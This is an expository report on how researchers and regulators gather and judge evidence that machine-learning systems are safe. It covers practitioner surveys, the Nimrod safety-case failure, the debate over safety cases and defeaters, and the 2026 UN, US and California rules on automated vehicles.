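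Surveys reach more people. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes one in which participants rate 43 proposed requirements for AI audits and can add objections or refinements in their own words. These comments matter because ratings can't show what is missing from the list. People with only academic experience could take part, so a high average rating might not reflect opinion in industry.

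In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. But some experts may move towards the majority just to finish the study, so researchers should publish the first-round answers as well as the final ones.

Trials, documents and observation provide evidence about what people do. The SMIRK team learned by applying AMLAS that project members needed training in the test measures, which few people would have predicted in a survey. Nouri and colleagues compared their DevOps review with company reports, but companies choose what to put in those, so internal test records would be better evidence. An observer could learn still more, for example that a team approves its hazard analyses after a five-minute discussion.

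### SMILE: 64 papers, six workshops and 49 respondents

The Swedish SMILE project checked a literature review with workshops and a survey. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. The team came from the research institute RISE, the Blekinge Institute of Technology, the engineering firm QRTECH and the truck maker Volvo.

The review team started with 14 varied papers on the safety of machine learning and followed their references and later citations until it had 64 papers. Of these, 29 were from 2002 to 2007, mostly about neural networks for flight control, and 25 were from 2013 to 2016, mostly about cars. The team sorted what it found into seven kinds of challenge and five kinds of solution. All seven kinds of challenge came from eight papers, so the literature's coverage of what is difficult depends on very few authors.

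Car industry experts discussed the subject at six monthly workshops, using the example of a camera that detects animals on the road. They confirmed the literature's finding that ISO 26262 does not fit neural networks, and asked, for example, what complete test coverage would mean for one. They kept returning to robustness, often using the word to mean just "something you can trust", although engineers define it as the ability to work correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions.

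Participants also encouraged the researchers to develop a safety cage that checks a network's inputs and hands control to conventional software when those inputs differ too much from the training data. But the researchers had repeatedly reminded participants to think about the whole system, which may explain some of the enthusiasm for this design.

The team then ran an online survey from 1 July to 31 August 2017, which 49 people answered. Twenty worked mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace, and 38 worked mainly in Europe. They rated the importance of each challenge and the promise of each solution on a five-point scale from "not at all" (1) to "extremely" (5). The preprint, *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), gives the median (the middle answer), the commonest answer and the number of people who gave no rating:

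| Item | Median | Commonest answer | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Challenges** | | | |
| Robustness | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Too many possible inputs to test | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Transparency | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Combining learned and conventional parts | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Specifying requirements | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Specifying tests | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Deliberate attacks | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| **Solutions** | | | |
| Simulated test cases | 4 | 5 | 8 |
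| Formal methods (mathematical proof) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Control theory | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Process guidelines | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Probabilistic methods | 3 | 3 | 10 |

Robustness was clearly the top-rated challenge. Of the 49 respondents, 29 called it extremely important (69% of those who rated it). Simulated test cases were the top-rated solution, with 18 respondents calling them extremely promising and 12 moderately promising.

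Borg and colleagues conclude that researchers and practitioners largely agree about the challenges but less about the solutions. Even on the challenges, their emphasis differs. The solutions in the papers most often address the lack of transparency in how a network reaches its answers, while practitioners put robustness first. Of the 31 solutions proposed in the papers, 22 use formal methods, control theory or probability, while practitioners prefer simulated tests.

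The disagreement about solutions is smaller than it seems, because formal methods and control theory have the same median as simulated tests. The wording also changed from "test case design" (ways to create effective tests) in the review to "simulated test cases" in the survey. Respondents may have been thinking of simulators they already used instead of the research papers counted in the review.

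The difference over transparency may partly reflect the respondents' limited knowledge of machine learning. Eight knew nothing about it, 25 had only a basic awareness, and nobody claimed to be an expert. Those who knew more tended to rate transparency as more important (a correlation of 0.61), closer to the view in the literature. Developers may have learned more in the nine years since the survey, so a new one could produce a different ranking.

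Respondents were more critical in answering an open question than in their ratings. The team asked them to comment on its finding that published solutions most often address transparency. Of the 16 who answered, eight said they had not expected the finding, seven agreed with it and one did neither. Some named other problems, such as uncertain sensor data and the knowledge gap between companies and regulators.

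The survey added priorities to the review's findings but did not remove any of the seven challenges, since each had a median score of 4 or 5.

The survey also came too late to determine what the project did next. Englund, Borg and Duran (2017) say in *SMILE*, the project's public report, that the team applied on 13 June 2017 for funding to build a safety cage, more than two weeks before the survey opened. Respondents weren't asked to rate a safety cage, although one, a car systems architect, wrote that autonomous driving would have to stay within "guard rails".

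Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, funded the work, which ran from October 2017 to September 2019 according to the agency's *SMILE II* page. Vinnova's *Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems* describes a later project that extends the research to delivery robots. In 2019, Borg's team believed that novelty detection was ready for use in a safety cage. The SMIRK trial later showed that a novelty detector could make a system worse at recognising construction workers. This problem doesn't appear in the published results of the workshops or the survey.

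### A workshop that added to the findings

Heyn et al. started from interviews and then compared the results with practitioners' opinions and the literature. Their ten interviewees, from five companies and a research project, described problems with specifying training data and runtime monitors. Two researchers extracted 194 statements and grouped them into preliminary themes, which they presented at a workshop. Two other members of the team then matched the statements to the revised themes, so that the first two researchers were not the only ones judging them. The final list has 17 challenges.

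The master's thesis behind the study, *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022), gives more detail about the workshop, which took place online on 25 May 2022 and lasted an hour. Participants rated their agreement with each theme and then suggested missing challenges. Most agreed with the themes, and the students added some of the suggestions to their results after discussing them with their supervisors. The published paper doesn't mark which of the 17 challenges changed because of the workshop, and it doesn't mention any that participants rejected.

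The workshop was not very independent of the study. Heyn et al. report 13 participants, all from the European research project that funded the work, and three of them had also been interviewed. The thesis reports 16, including the students' supervisors. It also uses "member checking" for a review of the themes with supervisors and research specialists, although the term normally means checking the findings with the interviewees.

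The comparison with the literature was informative too. Heyn et al. list earlier publications for 14 of the 17 challenges. They list none for the other three:

- Suppliers may keep the workings of a model secret.
- A monitor can slow the system down too much for it to meet its time limits.
- A monitor can reduce the number of correct detections.

A researcher with full access to a model and a powerful computer might never encounter these practical problems. SMIRK's novelty detector also had the last one.

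The evidence on secrecy is thin because the paper quotes only one interviewee, whose supplier would not explain how its network worked. It still recommends that companies avoid restrictive intellectual property protection. A workshop can confirm that such secrecy happens, but researchers would need to survey many buyers and suppliers to learn how often it prevents effective monitoring.

### What twelve interviews can miss

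Suppose that a share *p* of practitioners in a field use a certain practice, and researchers interview *n* of them at random. The chance that no interviewee uses it is:

P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 20% of the field uses the practice and there are 12 interviewees, this is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Rarer practices are much easier to miss:

| Share of the field that uses the practice | Chance that 12 people all miss it | Chance that 49 people all miss it |
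|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 8% |
| 10% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 7% | 0.002% |

Twelve random interviews would therefore uncover most of the common practices, but would give only a rough estimate of how common each one is. If 3 of the 12 interviewees use a practice, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 5% to 57%.

People at the same company tend to follow the same procedures, so interviewing twelve people from five companies may provide little more information than interviewing one person from each. If 20% of companies use a practice, there is about a 33% chance that none of five randomly chosen companies uses it.

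Real samples are also not random. In the Heyn study, company contacts proposed interviewees, and the researchers had no list of employees to choose from. A contact might suggest colleagues who speak well and are proud of their work. The SMILE team invited people from its own network and advertised in LinkedIn groups, so nobody can tell how many people saw the survey and ignored it. If companies with poor practices never accept such invitations, *p* is zero among the people the researchers can reach, and more interviews won't help.

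Researchers can reach new people by recruiting online, but it is harder to know who those people are. Naveed and colleagues consider false or inaccurate answers a major threat to their monitoring survey, especially from participants they recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They added questions to test these participants' attention and relevant experience. *Sustainability of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2025) used a survey of 203 people to check and extend interview findings on a different subject, and warns that some answers may be AI-generated.

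### Agreeing with a practice and using it

Participants have little reason to reject a list of sensible-looking findings, particularly if they know the researcher presenting it. In the SMILE survey, 11 of the 12 items had a median of at least 4. The challenges may be that important, but people also tend to agree with what they are shown. Researchers could measure this tendency by adding a few plausible items that no source supports. If respondents rate the invented challenges as highly as the real ones, the ratings are weak evidence that the real ones are important.

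Even sincere agreement from practitioners doesn't show that anyone uses a practice. Respondents can call simulated testing extremely promising without spending any money on a simulator. The engineers in the second round of interviews at Chalmers welcomed AI in far more of their safety work than they used it in.

The wording of a question determines whether it measures opinion or use. "Are runtime monitors important?" measures opinion, whereas a researcher who asks "Did your last release include a runtime monitor, and who set its limits?" is asking about a fact and can then ask to see the record. People may still exaggerate, but they have to be much more specific to do so.

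### A design that would give stronger evidence

Researchers might want to know how many companies hide their verification data from the developers who train the model. AMLAS requires this, and practitioners would probably endorse it in a survey. The researchers could first publish the claim they will test, for example that at least half of companies do this, and say what result would make them abandon it. People who did not work on the original literature review should then do the check.

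Researchers could choose 120 companies at random from a regulator's list of those with permits to test automated vehicles, or include them all if there are fewer. At each company, they would question a developer and a verification engineer separately. Both would describe their last release in their own words before seeing any list of practices, so that the researchers don't suggest the answers.

Suppose researchers approach 120 companies, 60 refuse, and 30 of the 60 that take part say they keep the data hidden. Chance makes this 50% share uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, but the refusals add more uncertainty. The true share among all 120 companies could be anywhere from 25%, if none of those that refused hides its data, to 75%, if all of them do. The researchers should therefore publish the number of refusals and put more effort into persuading those companies to take part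 than into enlarging the sample.

Next, the researchers would pick 20 of the 30 companies at random and ask for records of who had access to the verification data. If only 12 could show that the developers had no access, the estimate for the participating companies would fall from 50% to 30%. Some of the other eight might follow the practice without recording it, so the researchers would watch how a few of those teams handled the data during a release.

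Many companies would refuse to show such records to academics. Assessment firms such as the TÜV companies already examine confidential safety evidence, and could publish anonymous totals if their clients agreed. Those totals would cover only companies that hire an assessor, which are probably more careful than the rest.

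## Do safety cases make systems safer?

A safety case is a written argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe. Supporters have a plausible account of how safety cases could prevent accidents, but researchers have done little to test it. At least one safety case failed badly, leaving in place a fire hazard that later killed 14 people.

### How a written argument could help

A prescriptive standard lists the evidence developers must collect. DO-178C, the guidance for software in airliners, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs but doesn't explain why meeting them makes an aircraft safe. Rushby accepts in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) that the guidance has an excellent record. But that record is less relevant when developers build a new kind of system or want to use a new kind of test.

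Writing down the reasoning in a safety case can expose gaps in it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports a safety analyst's view that people who document an argument start to notice their assumptions and ask whether they have evidence for them. A written argument can also help readers, who, according to *Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011), find it hard to judge whether evidence is complete when it is scattered and nobody has stated the argument.

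A safety case also lets developers choose evidence that suits the system. For the factory press with a learned hand detector, they could explain why code coverage means little and instead offer tests with gloved hands in poor light. An outsider can then object to a particular step in the argument. A US government assessor in Cheng's study said that safety cases help regulators tell manufacturers more precisely what is wrong.

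All of this depends on someone looking for gaps and being able to act on them.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The fire resulted from design flaws that engineers had introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

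The aircraft had a safety case. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the inquiry report in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these was Hazard 73, a fire started by the duct. At the handover meetings, the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified, and gave the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully, and later rated Hazard 73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The engineers and crews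 who maintained and flew the aircraft took no part in the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In its current guidance, the ministry similarly expects people to have found most of the hazards of long-serving equipment already. People had seen warning signs in the Nimrod fleet, including fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in November 2004, but nobody removed the danger.

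Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, uses the Nimrod accident as evidence against them. Her paper *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* states that the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases, which overstates the findings. Haddon-Cave also blamed the design flaws, budget cuts and years of reorganisation, and concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

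The Nimrod safety case may have been worse than none, because it gave people a reason to stop worrying. One failure can't show how often safety cases have this effect.

### Can people argue fairly for their own system?

Leveson's main objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She argues that engineers can always produce evidence that something is safe, and that they will concentrate on that evidence if their goal is to prove safety. She recommends against certifying systems based on an argument for their safety. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) gives the longer version of her critique.

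Leveson prefers that regulators prescribe a rigorous process. Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway, objected on a mailing list for safety engineers that developers can select facts under any regime. He had also pointed out that you often cannot tell from beautiful records of a review whether it was effective. Leveson (2014) replied in the same thread, *NYTimes*, that a developer who must follow a specific process cannot choose what to tell the regulator.

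Both points are reasonable. A prescribed test is harder to leave out when the result is embarrassing, but a rule can't make anyone take the test seriously. Rule-makers also can't prescribe a test they haven't thought of, which is a serious limitation for learned components.

In the same *NYTimes* discussion, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it. This example may support Leveson's view, because civil aviation relies heavily on prescribed objectives such as those in DO-178C.

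Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil platforms in the 1990s, agrees in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that confirmation bias matters, but says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes emphasize rigorous challenge by the regulator so heavily. Leveson doubts that the US government could find, or would pay for, enough people able to evaluate whatever argument a company might write. The shortage of such people is probably worse for AI.

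A written argument might even make the assessor's job harder by drawing them into the author's way of thinking. One participant's summary of the *NYTimes* discussion lists this as a scientific disagreement. Siddique raises a similar concern about engineers who review AI-written hazard analyses.

### Late, long and too reassuring

Haddon-Cave found that the ministry's project teams routinely paid consultants to write safety cases, and that some consultants may never have seen the aircraft. For old aircraft, they often dug out decades-old design documents and ignored the effects of age. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints about railway safety cases. Leveson's testimony in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but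 do little to achieve it.

*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) rejects the idea that developers only ever produce a safety case at the end of a project. The researchers at York and Adelard who developed the method wanted it to influence the design from the start. Seven of Cheng's nine interviewees also recommended starting early and updating often. But Cheng and colleagues say that engineers rarely use safety cases early, though the literature often recommends it. This is therefore a better defence of the method than of what companies do. Carmakers that write their hazard analysis after the software will probably write the safety case late too.

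The same interviewees rated size as the biggest challenge, because readers get lost in large safety cases. Haddon-Cave has seen diagrams yards long, and safety cases that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Developers can divide the argument into modules, but Habli and colleagues consider it an open question how widely companies do this. Rushby adds that the team defining a claim and the team relying on it must understand it the same way, and that the usual notations don't ensure this.

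Diagrams can also give people too much confidence. Kelly, who helped develop the method at York, warned in an earlier article of an "illusion of pictures", in which complex coloured charts dazzle both their makers and their readers. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would describe how they manage risks instead of assuming safety. He also recommended that they be short, easy to understand and written in-house with the people who operate and maintain the equipment. That December, *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The ministry's 2024 guidance still calls them safety cases.

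Leveson also reports that some American companies promote safety cases as a way around existing rules, so that they can save money on hazard analysis and write whatever they want. Wilkinson replies that the North Sea regime was neither cheap nor easy for companies, and that it combined safety cases with prescriptive rules. A regulator worried about evasion can likewise demand a safety case on top of the required tests.

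### What accident records can show

Both supporters and critics of safety cases have cited accident records. In *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, Zotov (2021) says that the recurring major accidents in North Sea oil stopped after safety cases became compulsory. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that Leveson gave no source and that the published British data don't support her claim. The data Wilkinson cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they can't be used to compare accident rates before and after its introduction.

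Major accidents are too rare for such comparisons to settle much. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and they occur independently. The chance of a 20-year period without one is:

P(no accidents) = e^(−20/10) ≈ 14%

Few or no accidents in 20 years would therefore not be very surprising even if safety cases had no effect. Companies also change their equipment, training and management over that time, and any of these changes could reduce accidents.

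Leveson points out that SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, has an excellent record without safety cases. Wilkinson considers submarines a poor comparison for oil platforms. One organisation runs the submarine fleet, which has only a few designs, so detailed rules are practical. Oil platforms vary much more in design and belong to many companies. New robots and automated vehicles are more like the platforms in this respect, so good results from submarines may not carry over to them.

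### What researchers have found

A safety case is a type of assurance case, an argument that can also cover security and other properties. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015), a report for NASA, describes twelve example uses from a range of fields. In 2017 the same team asked what it means for assurance cases to "work" and collected seven claims, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and offer an efficient route to certification.

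Habli and colleagues note that the 2017 results rest entirely on earlier literature and interviewees' self-reports. The literature included very little systematic measurement. The claims are also too broad to test easily. For example, "more comprehensive" could mean that engineers find more hazards, or only that they write longer documents.

Slides by MITRE (2025), an American non-profit research organisation, draw on the 2017 study and rank forms of assurance from weakest to strongest: unsupported assertion, then test results and analysis, then reasoned argument from evidence. The ranking compares kinds of reasoning, not accident rates. A good argument adds to good test results but can't replace them.

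In 2003, the consultancy Vectra reviewed the perceived benefits of Britain's offshore safety case regime. It found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before preparing one. Views on safety culture were more mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

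Cheng and colleagues asked their interviewees about benefits and then had them rate each one:

| Benefit | Interviewees who raised it | Average importance out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating the safety argument | 7 | 3.86 |
| Thinking more rigorously about safety | 3 | 3.86 |
| Covering new systems that have no rules yet | 2 | 3.71 |
| Easy to understand and engage with | 4 | 3.14 |

Nine of the 45 people the team invited agreed to take part, so people who like safety cases may be overrepresented. All four average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of the nine gave ratings. The study is useful evidence of how safety cases might help, particularly with communication between developers and assessors, but it did not measure whether any system became safer.

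Habli and two colleagues found little empirical evidence, as of 2020, that safety cases help. All three work at the University of York, a centre of research on safety cases, so they had no obvious reason to play down the evidence. They say that most other safety activities also have little evidence behind them. A safety case takes money and time that engineers could spend on something else, so the useful question is whether it does more good than the alternatives, and in which circumstances.

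They also explain that this is hard to study because few safety cases are public, companies can't share their data, and no manager is likely to pay for assuring the same product twice. Smaller experiments are more practical. Researchers could plant errors in a set of safety evidence, give it to some reviewers with a structured argument and to others with a compliance checklist, and count the errors each group finds. This would test one step in the supporters' account, though results from a small example might not apply to a real aircraft.

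Habli and colleagues also want researchers to watch engineers at work. The manual effort of writing a safety case, which researchers often treat as a weakness, may be what makes engineers understand their system better. If so, a company that has an AI write the safety case could save time but lose most of the benefit.

### One defeater and a false claim

Several proposed improvements to safety cases require developers to look for reasons they might be wrong. A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim could be false or why the evidence might not support it. The author must answer each defeater with further argument or evidence, or show that it remains unanswered.

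Suppose a carmaker wants to show that a new pedestrian detector is good enough. Its safety case includes:

- Claim: the detector finds at least 95% of pedestrians in its operating domain.
  - Evidence: it found 9,700 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the test images (97%).
  - Defeater 1: the test images may show the same streets as the training images. The team has checked that they don't.
  - Defeater 2: labellers may have overlooked people in the test images. A second group has checked a sample and found almost no omissions.
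  - Defeater 3: the test cars saved an image only when their old detector found a pedestrian. The team has no answer.

The third defeater is serious because the people the old detector misses are probably the hardest to see, and few of them got into the test set. Collecting another 100,000 images in the same way would not help.

The team therefore takes random stretches of video and has people label every pedestrian. They find 2,000, of whom the old detector had missed 200:

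| Pedestrians | Number | Found by the new detector | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the old detector | 1,800 | 1,746 | 97% |
| Missed by the old detector | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,856 | 92.8% |

If these are 2,000 different people, chance makes the overall figure uncertain by only about one percentage point. The claim is almost certainly false, although the original test result was accurate. After retraining the detector, the team needs a new random sample that the developers have not seen.

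Engineers disagree about whether answering a defeater makes a claim more credible or only restores the confidence people had before anyone raised the defeater. Those who think it adds credibility argue that the claim has survived a serious attempt to disprove it. They seem right about the first two defeaters, since a team that has checked for repeated streets knows more than a team that never considered them.

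For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners with experience of real assurance cases. Their most common methods for assessing confidence were peer review, defeaters and checklists. The study shows that some practitioners already use defeaters, but it can't show how common this is across industry because the interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks.

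### Assurance 2.0 and independent challenge

Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, which makes defeaters part of a wider method. Developers first build a sound argument for the claim and can estimate how strongly the evidence supports it. They then look for defeaters and try to resolve them. Finally, they consider any remaining doubts and must explicitly accept them before the case is complete.

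For example, the carmaker's random video might contain only three people in wheelchairs. If the team can't collect more examples before release, it has to record that doubt and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, perhaps because the car will drive slowly and has lidar. A manager who approves the release then knows about the gap, whereas the ministry signed off the work on the Nimrod without knowing how many hazards were open.

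*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) says that a compelling argument must be indefeasible, which means that no new information would overturn it. But developers can only deal with the doubts that someone has thought of. A team that believes in its product may write down easy defeaters and miss the third one in the example. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research indicating that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

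*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes a method meant to reduce confirmation bias, late assurance and paperwork. These aims closely match the criticisms of safety cases, but to find out whether the method makes systems safer, researchers would still have to compare projects that use it with projects that don't.

Having outsiders write defeaters is a sensible precaution, but they need access to the raw data and enough time and skill to understand it. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but the adviser didn't read the reports. A safety consultant and former railway inspector told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that auditors tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A reviewer of the pedestrian detector would have to ask how the cars chose which images to save, instead of checking that a test report exists. Someone must also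 have the authority to delay the release if the answer is bad.

### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers want to calculate confidence in the top claim. In a typical method, an analyst assigns a probability to each item of evidence, and software combines these probabilities according to the structure of the argument. Other methods divide confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, much as CUBICS does with a detector's test results.

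The answer depends heavily on how the doubts are related. Suppose the top claim needs ten sub-claims, all of which must be true, and the analyst is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the top claim is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If each of ten sub-claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true ranges from 50%, if no two could be false together, to 95%, if they could only all be false together, for the same reason. Analysts rarely have the data to work out where in that range the true figure lies.

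The inputs are often guesses too. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for cars, gives an example in which rough estimates such as "about 60%" produce a confidence of 78.73662772635%. The extra digits are meaningless, but they make the result look like a measurement. The company also says that without numbers, engineers can't test how much the conclusion depends on each estimate.

A simpler method counts how many defeaters have been resolved out of the total, so the carmaker's claim would score 2 out of 3 before the extra test. The score doesn't reflect how serious each defeater is. If the team added seven trivial defeaters and resolved them all, the score would rise to 9 out of 10, but the claim would still be false.

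Rushby (2017) reports that Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed techniques for quantifying confidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they wrote that they knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give safety practitioners trustworthy results. Most proponents had only shown an example in which their technique gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway had little success reproducing worked examples, and some techniques gave implausible results. They concluded that the techniques need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system is fit for use.

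Rushby is more optimistic about probabilities, but acknowledges there is no generally accepted way to judge an argument that falls short of proof. Most of Diemert's interviewees preferred methods without numbers. They worried about the extra work, the lack of guidance and whether they could trust the results. Rough numbers can still help a team decide what to check next. If lowering one estimate from 95% to 80% would change the release decision, the team should examine the evidence for that estimate more closely, whatever total the software calculates.

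## How is the evidence presented to regulators, customers and the public?

Safety cases are long and often confidential, so most people who depend on a system see only part of the evidence, which the developer has selected or rewritten.

| Audience | What it must decide | What it usually receives | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessor | Whether the evidence supports the claims | The safety case and the records behind it | Work that nobody recorded |
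| Regulator | Whether to allow, restrict or stop operation | A safety case or a description of one, test results, crash reports | Most of the raw data |
| Buyer or operator | Whether the product suits its own site | Certificates, manuals, contract terms | The training data and the failed tests |
| Company management | Whether to release | Summaries from its own staff | Doubts that the summaries leave out |
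| The public | Whether to ride in the vehicle or accept it on the road | Self-assessments and crash statistics | The safety case and its pass marks |

### Independent assessors

Assessors normally see more of the evidence than any other outsider. They can ask for the test results behind a claim and question the engineers who produced them. European Union rules on fully automated vehicles, for example, require approval authorities or the testing organisations they appoint (known as technical services) to assess the driving system.

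An assessor's independence affects what they see. Nouri and colleagues describe SafeScrum, a way of developing safety-related software in short cycles. A quality assurer with safety knowledge works inside the development team, while the independent assessor belongs to a different organisation. The quality assurer can notice everyday shortcuts but may be reluctant to criticise colleagues. The assessor is freer to object, but depends on the team's records and on when the team hands them over. In the safe.trAIn project, the handover happened very late.

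Two assessors may reach different verdicts on the same evidence, especially under rules that set no pass mark. To reduce this, a UN working party has been drafting guidance for manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies on evidence, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### The UN rules on automated vehicles

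On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It adopted two texts because countries control new vehicles differently. In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's approvals. The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries that rely on self-certification.

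Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the safety case as the draft's "center of gravity". The manufacturer must argue that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk in its operating domain. It must also run a safety management system that auditors check, show that its simulators are credible, and report safety-relevant events after release. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or more tests.

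The draft contains no numerical performance limits. It requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which no finite set of tests can prove. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Like other goal-based rules, they depend heavily on how well each authority can judge an argument. Switzerland asked whether the requirements on authorities' competence would also apply to countries that accept another country's approval. The British representative replied that they would apply only to the authority that grants it. Passengers in one country may therefore depend on the skill of an authority in another.

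Regulation No. 185 is not in force as of December 2026. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries do so. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News had expected the rules, including this regulation, to enter into force about a month after the vote.

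Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the safety standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government said it planned to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027.

### American rules: more evidence for cars without steering wheels

The United States voted for the UN text, but the vote doesn't change American law. No federal rule requires every developer to submit a safety case before putting driverless cars on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and windscreen wipers but not the ability to drive. Most robotaxis meet these standards and need no special permission, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

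A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals usually needs an exemption. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA gave the robotaxi company Zoox the first exemption for a commercial passenger service, covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. NHTSA's guidance asks applicants for their safety case, operating domain, test mileage, fallback strategy, and plans for emergencies. The agency can change the operating conditions later, for example to let a small low-speed service expand.

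A company that removes the steering wheel has to tell NHTSA much more about its driving software than one that leaves the wheel in, even if nobody touches the wheel. The exemption rules were designed for unusual vehicles and do not sort companies by how risky their software is.

After release, companies must report certain crashes. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 reported crashes involving automated driving systems from June to the end of 2025, and 787 involving driver assistance systems that a person must supervise. These totals can't show which technology is safer, because they don't include the miles driven with each one. They also don't show who caused the crashes. The reports are more useful for finding problems to investigate. By July 2026, NHTSA's discussions with companies about them had contributed to seven formal investigations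 and prompted seven recalls.

NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving in March 2026. The law requires these to be objective, so NHTSA can't simply copy the UN's requirement not to cause a collision. The agency is funding a three-year consortium to gather data for the first standards (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). In June it withdrew AV STEP, its proposal for a voluntary transparency and evaluation programme (Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)).

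Congress has considered requiring safety cases. The draft SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to send one to NHTSA but let them certify it themselves, as Smart Cities Dive reports. A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026. A highway bill would require a safety case showing that a driverless truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one (FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*). The highway bill never reached a vote of the full House. According to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026), the next Congress will probably take up the subject again.

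### What California asks for

California requires more than the federal government. Under regulations approved on 28 April 2026, a car developer must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy its cars. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles at each stage. The developer must also prepare a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

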